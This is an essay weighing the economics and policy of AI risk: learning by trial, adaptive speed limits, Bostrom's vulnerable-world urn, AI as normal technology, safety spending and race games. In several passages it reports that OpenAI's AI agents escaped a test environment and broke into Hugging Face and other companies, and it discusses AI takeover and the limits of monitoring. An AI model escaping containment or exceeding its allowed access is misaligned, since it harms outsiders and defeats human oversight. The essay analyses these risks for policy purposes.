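The Toronto economist Joshua Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If a harmful AI is used at half of full scale, the chance of discovering the harm is 50%.

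Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. If people could learn nothing from the first period, AI would be worth using only if the chance of harm were below 25%. If they can learn whether it is harmful and stop if it is, full use is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm. At 30%, they lose 0.2 on average in the first period but have a 70% chance of finding that the AI is harmless and gaining 1 in the second, so the trial is worth 0.5 overall.

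If people cannot reduce their use later, the best choice is often a partial trial. At a 20% chance of harm, they should start at two-thirds of full scale, although they would start at full scale if there were nothing to learn. At 27%, they should start at 45% of full scale instead of not starting at all. These figures are calculated from Gans's payoff formulas because some of the general solutions in his January 2024 manuscript contain algebraic errors.

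This table shows how the chance to learn changes the best amount of early use. Optimists are people who think, on present evidence, that the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

| How people discover harm | If they can stop later | If they cannot stop later |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | More early use | Less for optimists, more for mild pessimists |
| By research alone | No change | Less for optimists, no change for pessimists |

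Gans thinks research alone will miss many of AI's harms because they depend on how people respond. Chatbots may make school assessment harder and discourage students at first, but over time they could give students new ways to learn. A social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once millions use it. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

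This is a good argument about the harms he has in mind, which include job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. It doesn't answer the ruin argument, because nobody can learn from a trial that kills everyone. In his model, people always reach the second period, however bad the first is, and can use what they have learned.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In practice, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both in one model. A company decides in each period how far to scale up. It may gain more than society if the technology succeeds, or suffer less if it fails, so it is more willing to take risks than society would like. A regulator has to set rules without knowing exactly what the company wants or what it is learning.

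Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast she would scale up the technology if she ran it herself with only her own information. She forbids the company to exceed the scale she would have chosen, but doesn't penalize it for growing more slowly. She revises the limit as new evidence arrives. For example, she might allow a million users this year, then ten million next year if serious problems remain rare, and no further growth if they don't.

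They prove that no other rule gives society a better guaranteed result. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, she can do no better than the path she would have chosen herself, and the limit achieves that. If the company knows more, it may decide to stay below the limit. Its extra knowledge can only help, because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, so any reason that makes it hold back would be enough for society to hold back too.

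Other rules can offer the same guarantee, including some that combine a limit with taxes or payments. But Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to change. With any of the others, a company that expected the rule to change could try to exploit that.

The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The technology is either good, so that more of it is always better, or bad, so that more of it is always worse.
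- Nobody can reduce its scale later.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The company is never more cautious than society would be.
- The regulator can observe the technology's scale and enforce the limit.

The last assumption is hard to meet for AI, because a company can develop a dangerous system before it has any customers. The guarantee also covers only the worst case for what the company wants and learns, not for how dangerous the technology is. The regulator still sets the limit by weighing expected gains against expected harms, so if she badly underestimates the danger, the limit will be too high. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that where to set such limits, who should decide and how to enforce them remain open questions.

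They add that slower scaling may also give people time to make a technology safer, for example by developing vaccines or passing laws. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule in that case, provided the regulator accounts for this extra benefit of waiting. Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself has a similar purpose, but the proof can't show whether he has put it in the right place.

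### What waiting can cost

Accelerationists can reply that waiting can do irreversible harm too. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as its benefits. If a cure is delayed, the people who die in the meantime cannot be saved later. A country that waits may also lose its chance to influence how its rivals build the technology. Option value favours whichever choice keeps more possibilities open, which isn't always delay. For humanity as a whole, though, a technology delayed by a few years can usually still be launched later, whereas extinction would rule out any later choice.

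They can also reply that too much caution prevents people from gaining the experience that would make a technology safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo make this criticism of the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In hindsight, they think the letter was premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Hindsight is also unreliable for judging rare dangers, because a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster looks safe afterwards nine times out of ten.

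### When a trial is worth the risk

Whether to learn by trial depends partly on whether a trial would detect the harm. Years without trouble are evidence of safety only if the harm would have appeared by then. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a trial with 30,000 users has a 95% chance. Small trials cannot reveal some harms at all. If an AI system could seize power only after millions of businesses depended on it, a trial with a few hundred businesses would not reveal the danger.

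Learning by trial also requires that any harm stay within the trial. A faulty chatbot in one school affects that school's pupils, but a virus that escapes from a laboratory can infect people who had no part in the experiment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so even testing some AI systems can harm outsiders.

Reversibility is often a matter of degree. A company can switch off a service that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Even a service it can switch off may be hard to give up once hospitals and banks rely on it. This is why Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a probability of being unable to stop using the technology, instead of treating every use as permanent.

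If the first signs of harm appear late, many more people may be using the technology by then. If use doubles every year, a harm that takes five years to show will affect 32 times as many users as there were at the start. If the harm spreads very fast after the first signs, people may understand it fully and still have no time to stop it.

Gans's case for learning by doing is strong where people can detect a harm early, contain it, reverse it and respond in time. These conditions probably hold for many everyday uses of AI, such as tutoring or customer service. Where people can do none of these things, the ruin argument applies, and they need to learn from research or from weaker systems that cannot cause the same harm. The same AI model can answer customers' questions and help design its successor, so it may make sense to allow the first use quickly and restrict the second.

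Gans suggests that governments also act before anything goes wrong, by funding AI designs that the market neglects so that companies can switch if the leading design proves harmful. His example is nuclear power, where early choices followed military criteria instead of safety and efficiency, and later developers found it hard to change course. A spare design would help if the leading one turned out to be biased or unreliable, but not if an AI had already taken control.

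## Whether the record of past technology carries over

When people can't safely try a technology out, they can still look at what earlier technologies did. SV Angel did so when it compared AI with the printing press and electricity, and much of Andreessen's manifesto relies on the same kind of comparison. The reasoning is an induction, which means that it goes from past cases to a new one:

1. Technology has, on balance, made human life much better.
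2. Most predictions that a new technology would bring disaster turned out to be wrong.
3. The new technology is the same kind of thing as the earlier ones.
4. So people should expect it to do more good than harm.

Humanity has survived every technology it has adopted so far, which is some reason to expect it to survive another. That reason is weaker if the new technology is unlike any before it. The record also could not include a technology that caused human extinction, because no one would be left to consult it.

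### What produced the good record

Strong evidence supports the first premise. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before the age of five, and now fewer than one in 25 do. Average income worldwide, adjusted for inflation, has risen more than tenfold over about the same period. Technology was not the only cause, but nobody could have fed and vaccinated eight billion people with the tools of 1800.

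Even writers who worry about technology tend to accept that it has done more good than harm so far. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), calls the combined effect of past inventions "overwhelmingly positive", but he also mentions peoples destroyed by other societies' inventions. European ships and weapons were a catastrophe for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia, so the balance depends partly on whose lives are counted.

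Governments also helped produce the good record. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), point to American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories, industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. The record therefore shows how technology turned out when it was both developed and regulated. That is a good argument against a permanent ban, but it doesn't show that technology would have done as well without the rules. Accelerationists can fairly answer that many of the rules came only after people had seen the harm. In the early decades of the car, for example, people did not think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

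### Disasters that did not happen

A prediction of disaster can fail because the danger was never real, because people heeded the warning, or because they were lucky. Only the first is a reason to take the next warning less seriously.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to classify. Nobody has used one in war since the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and only nine states have them. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts to stop the weapons from spreading. But he notes that the two sides had 70,000 warheads ready for use at the peak of the Cold War.

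Eighty years without nuclear war could easily have happened at different levels of risk. If the risk had been 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through eighty years would have been 92%. At 1% a year, it would still have been 45%. The absence of war therefore favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one. It counts heavily against a yearly risk of 5%, at which the chance would have been less than 2%.

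Forecasters still disagree about how likely nuclear war is. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus puts the chance of one before 2050 at 16% to 40%. This evidence does not let accelerationists count nuclear weapons as a false alarm or the risk-focused count them as a disaster.

The AI Futures Project also describes a case in which trusting the record went badly. In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen divided people's views of the new coronavirus into two schools. "Growthers" saw cases multiplying in Wuhan and expected the growth to continue. "Base-raters" thought the world seldom changes quickly, so very bad outcomes were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. This rule is often reliable, but it failed for COVID-19.

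One example chosen in hindsight proves little, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions a false alarm, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. Still, the growthers had direct evidence of how the disaster would happen. When people have such evidence about a new technology, it should count for more than the number of earlier warnings that proved wrong.

### What survivors cannot see

A selection effect arises when the way people get their evidence limits which cases they can observe. Only surviving societies can look back on their history, so no society can find its own extinction in its past.

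If the inhabitants of 1,000 planets all developed a technology with a 50% chance of killing everyone on each planet, about 500 planets would survive. Historians on each of them could truthfully write that no technology had ever ended their world. Historians on all 1,000 planets would write the same thing if the technology were harmless, so a historian who has only this record cannot easily tell whether the technology was dangerous. Philosophers disagree about whether survival is still evidence of safety. Some argue that it is, because more historians would exist if the technology were harmless.

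The selection effect hides only catastrophes that leave nobody to record them. People would remember an invention that killed a tenth of the population, and they can study near misses. The rarity of smaller technological disasters is therefore evidence for the accelerationist side. Anyone who expects a technology to cause extinction should be able to explain why smaller disasters would not come first, or point to some that have.

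### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. People cannot put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

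Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

Szilard could not have convinced other physicists to keep quiet without revealing the secret. If a government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why until some of them worked it out. If it had confiscated glass and batteries, people would have hidden some. Even if only one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, that would be 800 people today. In Bostrom's optimistic version of the story, people abandon many cities and live under strict surveillance, without glass or electricity. In the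 pessimistic version, law and order break down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

In 1933, nobody had yet discovered the physics that determined whether nuclear weapons would be easy to make, and nobody could have learned the answer from the history of earlier inventions. An accelerationist who reasoned from technology's good record would have made the same prediction whether the weapons were going to be easy or hard to make.

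The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's precise version, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems that require countries to cooperate.
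- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. This is a lower bar than extinction. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

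The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has not seen data to support the common claim that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage with weapons, germs or computers. He also warns that extreme cases are a bad basis for law.

Hanson is right that a thought experiment can't show how likely technologies like easily made nuclear weapons are. But a single discovery could make the world vulnerable, so the absence of a trend doesn't refute the hypothesis. His warning about extreme cases is a stronger objection to Bostrom's remedy. Bostrom says a general defence against such technologies would require real-time worldwide surveillance. That system would itself be dangerous, and governments would be building it against a threat that may not exist.

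A reader in the forum thread *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* objects that comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn makes disaster look inevitable, although Bostrom does not say that it is. If one ball in 1,000 is black and people keep drawing at random, they will eventually draw a black one. But inventors choose which problems to work on, and one invention can protect people from another. Bostrom also accepts that a period of vulnerability can end when people develop an affordable defence.

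### Which technologies to compare

The third premise raises the reference-class problem. A reference class is a set of past cases that someone uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Every new case belongs to many such sets, and the estimate can change a lot depending on which set is used.

Suppose that every technology in a class carries the same risk, r, of ending civilisation. The chance that none of n such technologies does so is (1 − r)ⁿ. If the class contains 1,000 inventions and none has ended civilisation, any risk above about 0.3% is implausible, because the chance of that outcome would be less than 5%. With 20 technologies, the limit rises to 14%. If the class contains only changes as large as industrialisation, its members may be just farming and industrialisation, and the limit is 78%. A broader class gives a tighter limit, but only if its members carry similar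 risks.

In *The "technology" bucket error*, Holly Elmore (2023) argues that "all tech" is not a valid reference class for forecasting because technology is not one kind of thing. A bucket error is the mistake of treating separate things as one. Anna Salamon, who coined the term, gave the example of a girl who denies having misspelled a word because she thinks the mistake would mean she can't be a writer. Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks people make the same kind of error when they treat all technology as good or all of it as bad. A plough, a computer virus and a glucose monitor have little in common except that they apply knowledge.

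She accepts that technological progress has been worth its costs overall, but says its supporters often leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, and asks whether restricting those weapons has held the world back. She suggests that "weapon" or "alien mind" could describe AI as accurately as "technology" does. Her own objection applies to those labels too, because they are also broad classes and most AI systems fit neither well. Her better suggestion is to use narrower comparisons, such as other machine-learning models when predicting what AI will be able to do, and to examine directly how a more intelligent system could cause harm.

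Matthew Barnett replied under the post that a general rule can be useful even if it has exceptions. He follows the rule that lying is bad, though he accepts that some lies may be justified, and he uses the rule as a reminder to ask for strong evidence before making an exception. He treats "technological progress is good" the same way, partly because he thinks many people are too pessimistic about anything new. He had not seen a good argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to an AI catastrophe by default.

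Julian Hazell answered that the risk could be too high even if the rule held. Someone might expect a wonderful future with 90% probability and an irreversible catastrophe with 10%. That person does not consider AI an exception to the rule, but the 10% risk may still be unacceptable. Barnett agreed that the existential risk from AI was far too high, and said he supported safety research and careful regulation.

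The main weakness of the induction is that its three premises, even if true, support only the prediction that a technology will probably do more good than harm. A policy also depends on how bad the less likely outcome would be. For Jones's planner with γ = 2, a 10% risk of extinction is too high if AI brings only fast growth but acceptable if AI also halves mortality. The history of other technologies can't show which case applies to AI.

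### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a much more detailed case for comparing AI with earlier technologies. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning a tool that people can and should keep under control and that will change society over decades. The term does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They assume that familiar patterns apply to AI "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". They apply this assumption to how technologies spread, but not to the probability of catastrophe, for which they think no useful reference class exists.

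"AI as Normal Technology" argues that change will be slow, and it distinguishes new AI methods from the products that use them and from people's adoption of those products. Electricity did not raise productivity much until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

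Adoption is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help predict the condition.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control. Except where speed matters, they think AI will not be much more capable than people who use AI themselves. They predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think companies can keep control without having a person approve every decision an AI makes, by auditing and monitoring the system, limiting its access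 to data, and installing circuit breakers that stop it if something goes wrong. They argue that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

For the dangers that remain, they recommend resilience, which is society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They would rather counter fraudulent emails by improving spam filters and browser security than by training models to refuse, because a model often can't tell whether a persuasive email is meant for marketing or fraud. They also want defenders to have powerful AI, and warn that restricting it to a few companies would create single points of failure. But they concede that some of their measures, such as encouraging companies to release models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

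Accelerationists can use this view to support their third premise, but their conclusion does not follow from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to repeat the harms of earlier technologies, including inequality and bad working conditions. They want governments to regulate how people use AI, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals still lacked a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. AI companies are the adopters that matter most to its forecast. They can use a new model for research immediately, so slow adoption in schools and factories would not stop their AI from improving quickly.

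The AI Futures Project also sees no reason why AI should stop improving at about the human level. Engineers spent two decades on self-driving cars, while a teenager learns to drive in a few months. The project concludes that the cars took so long because AI learns inefficiently from data, and that this may change. It accepts that auditing and monitoring are useful for early systems, but doubts that they would contain a system far more capable than its supervisors.

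*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that AI must therefore be continuous with past technologies. A technology can spread as slowly as electricity did and still become dangerous in a way electricity never was.

The comparison with past technology is weakest for dangers that slow adoption does not limit. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that deliberate misuse is one of these. A bank has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on AI, but a criminal attacking the bank does not. Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to misuse therefore depends on resilience and on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. If the AI Futures Project is right about automated research, slow adoption also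 would not limit the danger from a system that gets out of control inside a laboratory.

Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson accepted their account of the economy but not their account of the risks. He thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers did not foresee.

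### The evidence from 2026

Economic evidence from the first months of 2026 fits the normal-technology view. Kapoor and Narayanan report Thompson's findings that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Predictions of sudden mass unemployment had not come true by then, which gives some support to the second premise. But average growth also means AI had not yet produced the large gains accelerationists expect. If its benefits spread as slowly as those of electricity, a short delay in development may do less harm than Andreessen assumes.

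The evidence on AI research is harder to interpret. An August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In two such case studies, published in July, Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents did all the engineering but that the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases with mid-2026 models are a small sample, and doing all the engineering is a large contribution. Amodei, who can observe such work inside Anthropic, thinks AI is already speeding up progress drastically. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted a gradual increase in automated research, but the AI Futures Project also expects a gradual start.

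The attack on Hugging Face in July is a harder case for the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that badly behaved systems would fail in low-stakes settings. OpenAI's agents did misbehave in a test, but they escaped from it and broke into real companies. OpenAI discovered and disclosed the attack, so people had not permanently lost control. Even so, the attack weakens the assumption that people can find such faults without harming outsiders. It also weakens the objection that smaller disasters should come before a large one, because it may have been one of those smaller disasters.

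Kapoor and Narayanan cite the early internet as a precedent for recovery. Fifteen-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites, but security improved because companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and repaired it faster. They expect AI to give attackers an advantage again for a time, and they think hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk. The most capable freely available models are only months behind the leading ones, so restricting access would not protect these institutions for long. But Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' efforts to improve resilience underwhelming so far. The internet's history gives little reason to expect AI to become safer without similar work.

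## When reward and risk can be separated, and who chooses

The internet became safer without becoming less useful, because companies spent money on security. This does not fit the usual picture, in which society gets more reward only by accepting more risk. When a government raises a speed limit, for example, drivers save time and more of them die. Each possible limit is a point on a curve of time saved against deaths, and the government picks one. But seat belts move the whole curve, because they prevent deaths at every speed.

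Several companies and countries are developing AI at once, and none of them sets the overall speed, but the idea of choosing between reward and risk also assumes that someone does.

### Protective technologies first

Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of changing the speed of all progress. Suppose, for example, that a method for making a deadly virus spreads ten years before a vaccine against it exists, and the chance of a catastrophic release in that period is 1% a year. Over the ten years, the chance adds up to almost 10%. If researchers develop the vaccine first, most of that risk never arises, even if the method spreads just as soon.

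In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and his co-authors widened the idea beyond technologies that defend people against a danger to include safety features and less risky substitutes. Solar panels, for example, are a substitute for coal plants because they supply electricity without the emissions.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related proposal called defensive accelerationism, or "d/acc". He shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but wants inventors to favour tools that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority. Indoor air filters are one example. They remove both natural and engineered viruses, and a school can install them without waiting for an international agreement.

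It can be hard to tell in advance which technologies are protective. A program that finds software flaws helps a company repair them, but it also helps a criminal exploit them. Doctors use modified viruses to deliver a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy and to treat melanoma, but better tools for designing such viruses could also help someone make a weapon. AI safety research has the same problem. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that genuine safety work can also make AI more capable.

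This objection is weak for some technologies, because an air filter, for instance, cannot be used to start a pandemic. Governments could fund such clear cases first, but those technologies may not protect against the worst dangers. For example, air filters would not help against an AI that had taken control of a country's computers.

### What safety is worth

Charles Jones, who had earlier modeled how long a planner should run a dangerous AI, asks in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) how much society should pay to make it less dangerous. He again values a life at $10 million and places no value on future generations. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States (about $85,000). For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19,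 which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction is 1%, and society can spend money for ten years to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Because nobody knows the right assumptions, he also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, typically where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

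These shares look too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but lowering a 1% risk to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000 to each person. The model in his March 2025 draft appears to include ten years of spending in calculating the fall in risk, but only one year in calculating the cost.

A simpler test avoids this problem. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. Under Jones's main assumptions, it would lower a 1% risk by only about 0.03 points, but a 5% risk by about 0.17 points. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His argument for spending is therefore much stronger if the danger is as large as those researchers think and money can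 reduce it.

Gan considers a different resource, an AI company's computing power. In his example, the company uses 50% of it to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Extra safety research has to take computing power from one of the other two uses. If it comes from the share that serves customers, they get less service, but new capabilities still arrive on time.

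In the same 18-month scenario that Gan used to test risk ceilings, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% if customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service. If it starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best policy he tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss of service.

Much of the extra safety research should again come early. Where its computing power should come from depends on whether the company can switch its research computers to serving customers once the final model is finished. If it can, delaying the model hurts customers a lot, and they do better by giving up some service beforehand. If it can't, a delay hurts them less, and some of the computing power should come from capability research too.

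Gan describes this as a quantitative version of differential technological development. His numbers are illustrative, but they show that a large improvement may still leave a large danger. A 51% chance of catastrophe is far higher than Jones's planner would accept in exchange for faster growth and longer lives, unless the planner gives great weight to the distant future.

### Rewards and risks with the same source

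Some rewards and risks come from the same ability. Jones imagines a data centre full of AIs that are as good at biochemistry as Nobel laureates. They might cure cancer or invent a virus ten times as deadly as smallpox. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that an AI that could do nearly all human work would make a country much richer and, for the same reason, might let that country dominate others.

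When reward and risk grow together, a more capable technology can have a lower expected value. Suppose a technology has a 9% risk of catastrophe, with a loss of 90 if catastrophe occurs and a gain of 10 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 90 = 1. A stronger version doubles both the gain and the risk, so its expected value is 0.82 × 20 − 0.18 × 90 = 0.2. The expected value falls because doubling the gain raises the acceptable risk, at which expected value reaches zero, only from 10% to about 18.2%.

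Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep The Future Human argues that people can get much of the reward without the most dangerous systems. He thinks the greatest danger comes from AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He would stop companies from building such systems but let them keep developing narrower ones and capable tools that do not act on their own. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes can help chemists find drugs without being able to run a company or plan an attack.

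It is uncertain how much of the reward narrow tools would preserve. In Jones's earlier model, longer lives justified far more risk than wealth did. If narrow medical tools could bring most of the extra years, there would be little reason to take a large risk for the rest. But if curing ageing requires an AI that can plan and carry out its own research, we can't get that reward without the danger. Avoiding autonomous systems also does little to prevent misuse, since people can still use tools that have no goals of their own to do harm.

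### The dangers of central control

Safety measures can create risks of their own. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, discusses one in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025). She borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, meaning constant experiment and competition, and stasis, meaning a world planned for stability and control. Toner thinks some supporters of AI safety lean toward stasis, though she does not think safety requires it. These supporters often prefer a few leading AI projects, or even just one, and want to keep dangerous models in few hands. In 2023, many also wanted governments to license the training of the most powerful models.

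Toner's least favourite example is the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom describes as a defence against black-ball technologies. She thinks many technologies are grey rather than black, meaning that their danger depends largely on how society handles them. She also argues that preventing an AI catastrophe by giving a small group enormous power would not count as success.

But Toner accepts that AI could end dynamism too. A few people could use it to seize power, AI systems could take over, or people could gradually hand over control of their future. She therefore looks for measures that make AI safer without concentrating power, such as transparency, protection for whistleblowers and independent audits. She also supports openly available models, though she favors some caution before companies release the most powerful ones.

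Dynamism depends on some stability. People can experiment and compete only if contracts hold and the rules last long enough for them to learn what works. A technology that keeps changing those conditions could leave markets and local institutions no time to correct mistakes. More housing and cheaper energy change society in fairly predictable ways, while an AI that designs its successors may not. A person can therefore want to remove most barriers to building things and still want a collective decision before anyone builds AI smarter than people.

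### Could safety work make the final failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, give a more surprising argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety device, but it would only help her reach a height from which a fall would kill her. It is kinder to refuse, so that she falls now and breaks a few bones. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

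1. A safety failure will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful an AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and his co-authors present an argument that people should not make AI safer. They treat it as a puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is false. They do not apply it to every safety measure, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't help the scalpel become more dangerous later.

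An optimist would reject the first premise and say that safety can stay ahead of danger. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and institutions, and that preventing every disaster takes precision while causing one does not. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead.

If an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill a million, safety work reduces expected deaths only if it leaves less than a 1% chance of the later failure, and the optimist has to show that it does. This requirement may be too strict, because the comparison leaves out the benefits AI would bring before it failed and assumes that the early failure ends the danger.

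The second assumption is doubtful. The climber with broken bones goes home, but a company whose AI fails may repair it and carry on, so people would suffer both the early failure and the later one. Cappelen and his co-authors recognise this problem with the example of a terrorist who will attack a village, a town and a city. If nobody can save the town or the city, saving the village still saves lives, even though the first successful attack is then larger. They doubt that AI is like this, because an early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones.

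The attack on Hugging Face gives their reply some support, since it helped change Amodei's mind about pacing AI. But people can also learn from tests and minor incidents without leaving AI unsafe on purpose.

The argument is strongest against safety work whose main effect is to let a company release something more dangerous. It applies much less to measures that limit the damage however powerful the technology is. Cappelen and his co-authors give the example of handles fixed to a cliff, which make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she slips.

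### Two companies and a shared danger

Jones's planner and Bostrom's decision-maker choose for everyone. Suppose instead that two companies, each deciding for itself, are competing to build a powerful AI. The winner gets a prize worth 100. Each company would lose 100 in a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. The probability of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 15% if only one hurries and 25% if both do. Companies that move at the same speed are equally likely to win, but one that hurries alone wins four times out of five.

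A company that hurries alone has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 53. The table shows one company's expected payoff in each case.

| | The other is careful | The other hurries |
|---|---|---|
| This company is careful | 42.5 | 2 |
| This company hurries | 53 | 12.5 |

Each company does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Both therefore hurry, and each has an expected payoff of 12.5 instead of the 42.5 it would have if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone outside the companies faces the same 25% risk with no chance of winning the prize.

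If each company lost more than 205 in a catastrophe, both would do better by being careful. So competition over AI is not always a prisoner's dilemma, and the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects that description. Company leaders who expect to die in a catastrophe may have reason to be careful, but they may still hurry if they think a rival will build the same system anyway and their own restraint would save no one.

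*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this case as a race between two players. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) sets out the payoffs. Let V be the value of the technology, S the share that goes to the player who comes second, I the cost of leading, π the probability that the technology is safe, and D the damage each player suffers if it is not. Then

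leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The damage term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. Suppose S is 20%, I is 10, π is 90% and D is 1,000. Each player then wants to lead if V is above about 19, although the leader expects a loss unless V is above about 153. If V is 100, the leader expects to lose 38 and the follower 82, so both try to lead even though both would prefer that there were no race.

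The cancellation depends on the assumption that coming second is the only alternative to leading. If holding back would make a catastrophe less likely, D would matter again. The model also assumes that safety improves at the same fixed rate for both players.

### How competition changes speed and safety

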